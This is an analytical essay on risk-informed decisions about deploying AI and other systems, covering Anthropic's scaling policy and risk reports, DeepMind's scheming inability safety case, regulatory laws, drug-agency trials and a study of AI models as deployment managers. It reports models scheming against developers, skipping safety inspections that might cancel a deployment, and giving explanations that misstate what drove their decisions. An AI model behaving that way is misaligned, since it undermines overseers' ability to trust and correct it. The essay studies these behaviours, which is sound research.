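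Waymo's process allows the company to suspend the risky part of its service without stopping the rest. But the state acted before the company's own nationwide pause. A construction problem also returned within six months, which suggests that the review in between went wrong. Either the target for construction sites was too lenient or the tests did not resemble the closures that the cars encountered. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know the target.

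The crash figures could not have revealed the problem, because there were no crashes. The relevant criteria were those for traffic rules and impeded progress, but under a qualitative judgement an excellent collision record can outweigh them. Ordinary freeway miles are also poor evidence of how a car handles closures. To show with 95% confidence that a car mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a failure, however many miles it drove between them.

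### From fixed thresholds to an overall judgement

Developers of general-purpose models began with rules that left less to judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version set required safeguards for each level of capability, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. No amount of benefit could make up for missing safeguards, so they worked like a minimum level in multi-criteria analysis.

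Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that its models had often come close to a threshold without clearly passing it (Anthropic, 2026). By then the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. A trial that ends after a release has no value of information for that release, though it may help with the next one.

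Anthropic's other reason was that one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

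Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. Developers could answer this with an expected-value calculation, but the policy doesn't require a probability, a weight or an estimate of what more testing would be worth. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic discussed the benefits of its position in the industry for about four pages and weighed risks against benefits in less than one.

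The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that the company broke promises that others had relied on. In a second post, thezvi calls the new text a plan of action, not a set of commitments, which fairly describes most of it. Anthropic found that a fixed rule can force a bad decision when the evidence is unclear. But outsiders can check whether a company kept such a rule, and they can hardly check whether it made a "strong argument", especially when the same executives write the plan, approve the report and decide on the release.

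### What the risk reports contain

Anthropic's 186-page second report, from August 2026, covers AI systems that work against their users or developers in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report models misaligned AI more formally than the other two dangers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi approves of assessing both the absolute risk and the risk added to what other companies already cause, but finds it odd that cyberattacks are missing from the core dangers.

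The ratings are in words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's document, reports that the risk from misaligned AI rose from "very low" to "low". A reader can't compare "low" with an acceptance limit, because it could mean a probability of 0.1% or 1%. In the earlier example with a possible loss of 10,000, release was worthwhile at 0.1% and a serious mistake at 1%.

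The report also lowered an earlier verdict about biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, and the company had based its February rating partly on safeguards that were not fully running. An assessor should include in the calculation the chance that a safeguard has failed unnoticed, as well as the chance that an attacker defeats it. In the earlier example with novices, the AI added 0.02 successful attacks a year with safeguards and 0.16 without them. If there is a 10% chance that the safeguards are off, the expected addition is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.034 attacks a year, 70% more than if they were certain to be on.

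Outside reviewers have found weaknesses too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the part of the February report about automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. The models had reached the top of the available tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were judging their own employer's product. METR published two versions of its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines of the later one (METR, 2026).

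By August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release the stronger Model 2 to the public.

Keeping a model inside the company still carries risk. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the faster research that METR found at Anthropic came from using unreleased models, and staff using the strongest one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. For such a model, the decision about internal use matters at least as much as the decision about release. An analyst who gives "do not release" a value of 0 ignores the effects of using the model inside the company.

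### A threshold near the measured value

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) still has one numerical threshold, for models that speed up AI research. The company crosses it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress, which the policy defines as two years' worth of progress in one year. For example, if a normal year's improvements multiply the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

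In its August report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR's own study in November estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is between 35% and 55%. This is only an illustration, because the policy uses a slightly different comparison. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who read the study as showing that Anthropic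 had already crossed the policy's threshold.

A strict threshold treats 1.97 and 2.03 as different situations, although the danger is almost the same. An expected-loss calculation would use the whole range and lead to slightly stronger safeguards at each step. The threshold has the advantage of forcing the company to make a public statement. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that waiting for measurements would have meant acting late, because a benchmark reflects research that has already happened. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

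Forecasts are harder to check than measurements, and Anthropic had METR remove much of the evidence from its public report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. The second reason is a good one, but removing the evidence means the public can't verify the numbers behind one of the most important decisions the company makes.

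On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. They therefore have to decide how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

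This is a good argument for examining the options between yes and no, but it doesn't settle when to choose no. In KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A decision analyst would ask what probability of disaster would lead him to stop, and which test results would raise his estimate that high. The same questions apply to ending a delay. The value of a six-week pause is what staff learn or fix during it, so it should end when they have a particular result, such as the new systems passing a security test.

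### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also held back models several times. In August, Axios reported that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. KTVU reported that in late September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour.

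A "cannot rule out" standard requires evidence that a model is safe, but it needs a probability threshold to work as a rule. In the earlier example of a dangerous-capability test, a model that passed the better test still had a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. Whether that is low enough to rule out danger depends on how severe the harm would be and how burdensome the safeguards are.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a new procedure in which OpenAI writes a safety case and holds a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company can also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The procedure fits the reasoning behind staged deployment, since a developer can learn from each stage only if it can still stop there. Staff use is risky for a model that can break into computer systems, so the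 first review has to be strict enough without relying on the second.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for misuse, for automated AI research and for misalignment. In the September 2025 version, an internal governance body judges whether the safety case for a model that reaches such a level is adequate. The company also published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by **scheming**, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

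1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the ability to act as stealthily as the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests showed that the model lacked at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clear structure but report that they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also didn't specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

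Their main objection is to the first step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' own $1 billion mark. Both accidents show that ordinary checks can miss a single very harmful change even when nobody is trying to hide it, but they don't show that a scheming model would succeed in the same way.

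This objection also affects which test to run next. Suppose Google DeepMind is 99% sure that the model lacks the two abilities, but only 90% sure that a scheming model would need both. If these judgements are independent, the probability that the argument holds is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Better ability tests that raised the 99% to 99.9% would raise the total only to about 90%. Studying whether small, unconcealed changes can cause severe harm would be much more useful.

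| Developer | Who decides | Basis for the decision | How it expresses risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Safety Board, after a committee's recommendation | Twelve criteria, judged together | Numerical targets, mostly unpublished |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Argument that benefits justify the remaining risk | Words such as "low", and a factor of 2 for the pace of research |
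| OpenAI | Leadership, with advice from an internal safety group (2025 framework) | Safety case reviewed at each stage | Capability levels defined in words |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance body | Safety case for each critical level reached | Capability levels defined in words |

### When a rival might release anyway

The hospital gave "do not deploy" a value of 0 because nothing would change if it didn't use the tool. When a developer holds back a model, it may prevent little harm, because rivals may release a similar one anyway.

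Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 20 and a catastrophe would cost 10,000. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if one company releases such a model and 1.05% if two do, because the second gives attackers little extra help. If the rival will hold back, releasing is worth 20 − 100 = −80. If the rival will release, it is worth 20 − 5 = +15. With a probability *q* that the rival releases, the value is

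−80 + 95*q*

so the developer should release if *q* is above about 84%.

The decision now depends on a forecast of what a rival will do, and a company that wants to release has a reason to make that forecast high. At *q* = 84%, where the developer is indifferent, learning the rival's plans for certain would be worth 0.84 × 15, or about 12.6 units. Evaluators working inside every leading company could supply some of this information.

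Even accurate forecasts can lead to a bad result. If each company expects the other to release, both do. Together they bring benefits of 40 and an expected loss of 105, a total of −65. If both had held back, each would have got 0. Anthropic describes a similar problem in the introduction to version 3.1. If careful developers pause while others go on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. In April 2026 it said this had not yet happened.

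Anthropic's policy makes some promises conditional on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it has done so. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

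These conditions cover only the two ends of the range. If there is a 30% chance that the rival will release, releasing is worth −80 + 28.5 = −51.5, so the developer should hold back. But a 30% chance is not clear evidence that no competitor will release, so the promise to delay doesn't apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell which case applies, and says it remains free to pause in any of them.

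The board and the trust must approve a risk report if an argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This safeguard is sensible, but it would be stronger if the report had to state the probability that a rival would release its own system and the reasons for that estimate.

Other developers have similar clauses. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind notes in its framework that one company's security measures do much less good if others don't adopt them.

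### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice prompt developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Early company policies helped to inform these measures, which Anthropic counts among the policies' successes.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to risk-informed evaluation. Developers who sign it agree to define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, using measurable tiers, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. The criteria must include a safety margin. If a tier begins at a test score of 60 and the tests could understate the model's abilities by 10 points, the developer should act at 50.

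The code lets each developer set its own risk tiers and safety margin and judge whether the risk is acceptable, so two companies could accept very different risks and both comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer who doesn't sign still has to show the European Commission that it meets the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, relies mainly on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds, reduce risks and review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy. They must follow their own framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no limit on risk and requires no licence, so a company with a weak framework could comply more easily than one with a strict one.

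California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its own policy for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence, and handles the legal definition in separate documents. A "low" rating for catastrophic risk in its risk reports therefore does not apply to incidents of the size that the California law covers.

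New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Three major proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to a December 2026 report by the newsletter Transformer. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and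 make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

Guerreiro and colleagues argue for requiring regulatory approval rather than taxing harm. Their argument also applies to liability, because a developer who is optimistic about safety doesn't expect to pay much. But approval works only if the regulator estimates the risk better than the developer does, so a regulator would need access to the private evidence that Anthropic left out of METR's public report.

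Amodei also supports mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, and having evaluators inside the companies. He has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. How useful the wait would be depends on which tests can be finished in 90 days. A test of whether a model can break into a simulated network should fit, but a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported may not.

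## Do these methods lead to better decisions?

The arithmetic behind these methods is correct, but people can still put in poor numbers or choose the weights that give the answer they want. An analysis can also take weeks without changing the decision. Drug regulators face decisions much like the hospital's, because most medicines help some patients and harm others, and they have tried multi-criteria analysis on these decisions.

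### What happened when drug regulators tried them

Between October 2010 and February 2011, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, tried the method with regulators in France, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. Each agency picked a drug then under review. Four to six people who knew the drug spent a day with a facilitator, choosing criteria, setting swing weights and testing the result. All five groups finished a model within the day. The official reviews continued separately.

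The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011) illustrates the method with an invented arthritis drug because the real drugs were confidential. A low dose scores 55 out of 100, a high dose 50 and a placebo 44. The harms carry 43% of the total weight, and the placebo scores higher than the low dose only if that share rises to about 74%. Assessors who disagree about how much the harms matter could therefore still agree on the low dose.

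The workshop groups also found that assessment reports often did not define the measured effects, so the groups had to search the web for definitions.

A larger project, PROTECT, brought regulators, drug companies and universities together from 2009 to 2015. It recommended 13 methods and tested them in eight case studies, according to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*. Hughes, Waddingham and colleagues, who report its conclusions in *Recommendations for the methodology and visualisation techniques*, think a simple framework listing the benefits, harms and uncertainties would be enough for most drugs. Harder cases may need a full model, which can take longer than a regulator's deadlines allow. Teams worked faster in the second round of case studies, once they had some practice.

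PROTECT could not show that the methods would have changed any approval, because its teams modelled drugs that were already on the market. They tried to use only data from the time of the original decision, but they already knew what had happened after approval. One drug, rimonabant, was approved in Europe for weight loss in 2006 and left the market in January 2009 because of serious psychological side effects, including suicide, according to *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making*. The evidence for the withdrawal came from patients who took the drug after approval, so a multi-criteria analysis in 2006 would not have included it. A value-of-information analysis might have shown that a longer trial was worthwhile.

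The European Medicines Agency adopted the simplest part of decision analysis, an "effects table" that lists each benefit and harm with its data and the remaining doubts. Its *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) recommended a six-month pilot of the table and reserved full multi-criteria models for difficult or contentious drugs. The legal article *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19* explains that the agency accepts such models but does not require them, partly because of open questions about how best to use and communicate them.

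Companies sometimes submit their own decision analyses to regulators. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022) describe one on extending the use of the vaccine Gardasil, in which vaccination scored 66 and no vaccination scored 46. They recommend the method to all regulators. Phillips also helped to write PROTECT's recommendations, and much of the favourable evidence comes from people who developed or promoted the methods.

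The FDA also settled on a mainly qualitative table. By 2020 its drug centre had a small staff to help reviewers with harder decisions, as Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026) describe in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*. In the staff's best-known case, a company wanted to sell ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, to people who had not yet had a heart attack or stroke. The first assessment suggested the drug caused more harm than it prevented. The reviewers then weighted six outcomes, such as a heart attack and a fatal bleed, by seriousness. This led them to re-examine some uncertainties, and the FDA approved the drug for patients at high risk.

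In that case the analysis affected a real decision, but Eggers and colleagues do not report whether patients are better off as a result. The FDA closed the support staff in 2025.

The European workshops took less work. Each occupied about five people for a day, plus some preparation and a 30-page write-up. The facilitators say the effort roughly halves once people know what to expect, but concede that for many drugs the improvement might be too small to justify even that.

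### Structured and unaided judgement

For a rough comparison, participants in the EMA's workshops rated their agency's usual process in the morning and the modelling session in the afternoon, using the same 20 questions and a seven-point scale. Among the 19 people who answered both times, the session's average score was higher on every question, and 1.12 points higher overall. The largest gain, 2.95 points, was for how easily people could test the effect of different points of view.

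This is weak evidence because there was no comparison group, the people who ran the workshops also evaluated them, and the agencies had picked drugs that seemed to suit the method. The questions were also about whether the process was helpful, not whether it reached the right answer.

The survey of drug companies in *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment* has the same limits. In it, 18 of 20 companies said they used a structured approach, which need not include any calculation. Some said it led to fewer and shorter meetings, and one interviewee said it had led the company to stop trials at a late stage.

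Psychologists have stronger evidence on a narrower question, whether a formula predicts better than an expert. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies. This supports using a formula to combine evidence, for example to estimate the chance that a scan reader will fail at the hospital. It gives less support for using one to make the whole decision, which also depends on how much weight the hospital gives a missed bleed, because no later event can show whether that weight was right.

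Decisions are also hard to grade because a good one can turn out badly. The hospital is right to deploy at a 10% chance of failure, but the system will still fail one time in ten. If panels chose wrongly 30% of the time without a structured method and 20% of the time with one, and someone could later tell which choices were wrong, a trial would need about 290 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FDA's drug centre makes several hundred major decisions a year, so a large regulator could run such a trial, but a single hospital or AI developer could not.

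### Objections to the numbers

Scores of 71 and 70 both come from rough judgements, even though they look like measurements. Adding a simulation can make this false precision worse. Hughes and colleagues warn that running a model thousands of times with varied inputs can make people overconfident, because it covers only the uncertainties someone thought to include. All the simulations in the PROTECT project assumed that a drug's benefits and harms vary independently. In one case study, the weights came from a few medical experts on the project's own team.

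Supporters reply that unaided judgement also contains weights, but nobody can check them because they aren't written down. The arthritis example supports this. Three of its measures count the patients who improve by at least 20%, 50% and 70%, so a patient who improves by 70% counts three times. The facilitator asked whether the combined weight should be lower, but the assessors thought it realistic and kept it. A reader who disagrees can use the published numbers to halve all three weights, which would be impossible if the assessors had written only that the benefits outweigh the harms. The low dose's lead over the placebo then shrinks from 11 points to about 7, so the double counting doesn't change the winner.

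Written weights also make it possible to compare decisions. Two PROTECT teams modelled drugs that can cause the same rare brain infection. Both gave the infection about five times the weight of another potentially life-threatening harm, though Hughes and colleagues say this could be a coincidence. The infection had 56% of the total weight in one model and 13% in the other, but the ratio is the right comparison because those shares depend on what else is in each model.

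A second worry is that people choose the numbers to fit a decision they have already made. Suppose a drug prevents 12 heart attacks and strokes per thousand patients and causes 16 serious bleeds. If all of these count equally, the drug does more harm than good. If a bleed counts half as much as a heart attack or stroke, the net benefit equals preventing 4 heart attacks or strokes per thousand patients. Reviewers who know the trial results know which weights lead to approval. Setting the weights before seeing the results helps, but experienced reviewers can often guess the results. A better safeguard is to publish the break-even weight, here 0.75, and ask doctors outside the case whether a bleed is more or less than three-quarters as bad as a heart attack or stroke.

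Developers may also learn to satisfy the criteria without making the system safer. Suppose a vendor adds attractive explanations to its scan reader, raising its transparency score by 40 points, while an update makes it miss three more bleeds a year. With the managers' weights, the explanations add 8 points to the total and the missed bleeds subtract 7.5, so the tool scores higher even though it has become worse. Minimum levels limit this, as does scoring transparency by whether the explanations help radiologists catch more of the tool's mistakes. Dropping the scores would not solve the problem, because attractive explanations can impress a panel that doesn't use scores just as easily.

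The last objection is that a score lets everyone avoid responsibility. Chisholm and colleagues list as an advantage that the inputs come from the whole group and can't be attributed to any one participant. This probably helps people speak freely, but it also means nobody has to answer for the weight given to a missed bleed. The European workshops made this worse by recording the weights without the reasons for them. Recording the reasons would have taken another hour or two.

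FDA reviewers had the opposite fear, that decision analysis would take the decision away from them. In *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*, Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues (2026) write that these frameworks do not produce automatic decisions. That is true of the method, but a committee can still treat the total score as the decision. One person should therefore sign the decision and explain in writing why they followed the score or departed from it.

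### Does the decision maker understand the case?

A signature means little if the person signing has not understood the analysis. People are more likely to sign without understanding now that AI systems can write safety documents that look coherent but that nobody has thought through. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision makers show that they understand the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they face this decision rather than a different one.

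The method has two parts. Technical staff first write down why the available understanding is good enough for the decision, including which simplifications they made and how the argument compares with practice in other fields. They also look for what Barrett and colleagues call "pathological coherence", where an argument is consistent only because its writers left out awkward facts or dissenting experts.

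The decision maker then writes a personal statement. For each of the four subjects, they must show that they can follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict the effect of changes, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. They also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A hospital director does not need to know how a scan-reading network works internally, but should know how unusually clear test scans would affect the argument. Directors may rely on experts for parts of the case if they give reasons for trusting those experts.

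Four people tried the method over twelve weeks, playing technical experts and decision makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people. Its chief executive wants to use an AI agent to write the robots' software. The company requires a very low risk of injury, and losses from faulty code must stay below $10 million.

The agent would run on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, so the team began with DeepMind's safety case on scheming. It was little use to RobotCorp because it concerned Google's own staff and safeguards, and its reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.

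The team could not justify general use of the model, so it narrowed the plan to a coding agent for the product developers and added more safeguards. A comparison with official advice on disloyal employees revealed dangers the team had missed, such as an AI that manipulates staff. Because the team still lacked evidence that the new safeguards would work, it changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in the safeguards and in evidence for a later decision.

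The method was probably most useful for adding a third option, which was to improve the agent before deploying it. Suppose that using the agent today would lose 20 units on average. If RobotCorp can only deploy or not, the best it can do is 0. But if spending 3 units on safeguards has a 40% chance of producing an agent that gains 20, the investment is worth 0.4 × 20 − 3 = 5.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that analysing the team's understanding drove the engineering. But the trial had no comparison group, and an ordinary safety review might have revealed the same gaps. One of the people who ran the trial had developed the method. The team also wrote tests for decision makers but never gave them to anyone, so nobody knows whether a busy chief executive would take them seriously or whether passing them leads to better decisions. In a large company, a chief executive may rely on a technical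 director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how anyone in that chain could show that their trust is justified.

### Do AI models ask for safety evidence?

AI agents may also take part in these decisions, for example by preparing a release and deciding which checks to run first. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model played a manager about to deploy an AI system in medicine, fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. It could inspect safety evidence first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling the deployment earned 0.

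The experiment varied four things besides the field:

- the chance that an inspection would find a problem (10%, 40% or 70%);
- how serious such problems usually were, from a documentation error to bias against a protected group;
- the cost of inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a mandatory review that might cancel the project);
- whether the evidence was a report on offer, a report that might exist in the records, or a pile of background material.

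This gave 900 scenarios, and each model was run on each one five times. When a report was available, Opus inspected it 96% of the time, Sonnet 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%.

Severity had the largest effect on inspection rates. o3 inspected 15% of the time when problems were negligible and 89% of the time when they were highly severe. Probability had a much smaller effect. Increasing the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% raised the inspection rate by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet. Opus nearly always inspected.

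Tafveez finds the weak effect of probability notable because the models nearly always said they chose by weighing expected costs and benefits. If a problem is certain to cause a failure, finding it saves 150 points, so inspecting is worth 15 points at a 10% chance of a problem, 60 at 40% and 105 at 70%. A manager who cared only about points would spend 10 on the inspection at the lowest probability but not 30, and would spend 60 at the highest. If the two more serious kinds of problem always cause failures and the two milder kinds never do, the share of cases worth inspecting rises by 25 percentage points between the lowest and highest probability. The models' response was therefore somewhat too weak, but not extremely so.

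At high severity, the models almost always inspected, even when inspecting took more points than it could save. That is wasteful if only the points matter, but the score doesn't count the harm a biased system would do to people, and a manager who cared about those people would inspect more often.

The models' reaction to cost has clearer practical consequences. In a follow-up with 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and carried no conditions. When it cost 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Some of those refusals were correct by the calculation above, but in a real company the cost of looking something up often has nothing to do with the value of the information and may just reflect an awkward records system.

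Some models also inspected less often when doing so could cost them the project. When inspection was free but any problem found would have to be fixed, possibly delaying or cancelling the deployment, o3 inspected 40% of the time. Without the mention of delay or cancellation, it inspected 86% of the time. This is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts an ideal decision maker, because the evidence was not really free if looking at it could take away the option to deploy.

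Once they had the evidence, the models mostly used it well. When the finding called for a halt, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases. But when GPT-5.5 or o3 chose to go ahead with partial fixes, more than nine in ten of their explanations named no specific action that anyone could check later. (Another AI model sorted the explanations, and its labels for this stage are approximate.)

A model's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to what influenced its decision. In another follow-up, Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection and changed one detail. When the chance of a problem rose to 70%, Sonnet mentioned the change in more than 90% of its explanations but reversed its decision in only 30% of cases. When a report with no new information about the risk replaced the loose background material, the models changed between 48% and 80% of their borderline decisions but mentioned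 the report in only 20% to 68% of their explanations.

Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers also told each model in a single message that evidence existed and what it would cost, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would notice for itself that a safety report was missing. To avoid depending on the agent to notice, a company can show it the safety report automatically, and the company's software can block a system's release until a named person has read the findings.
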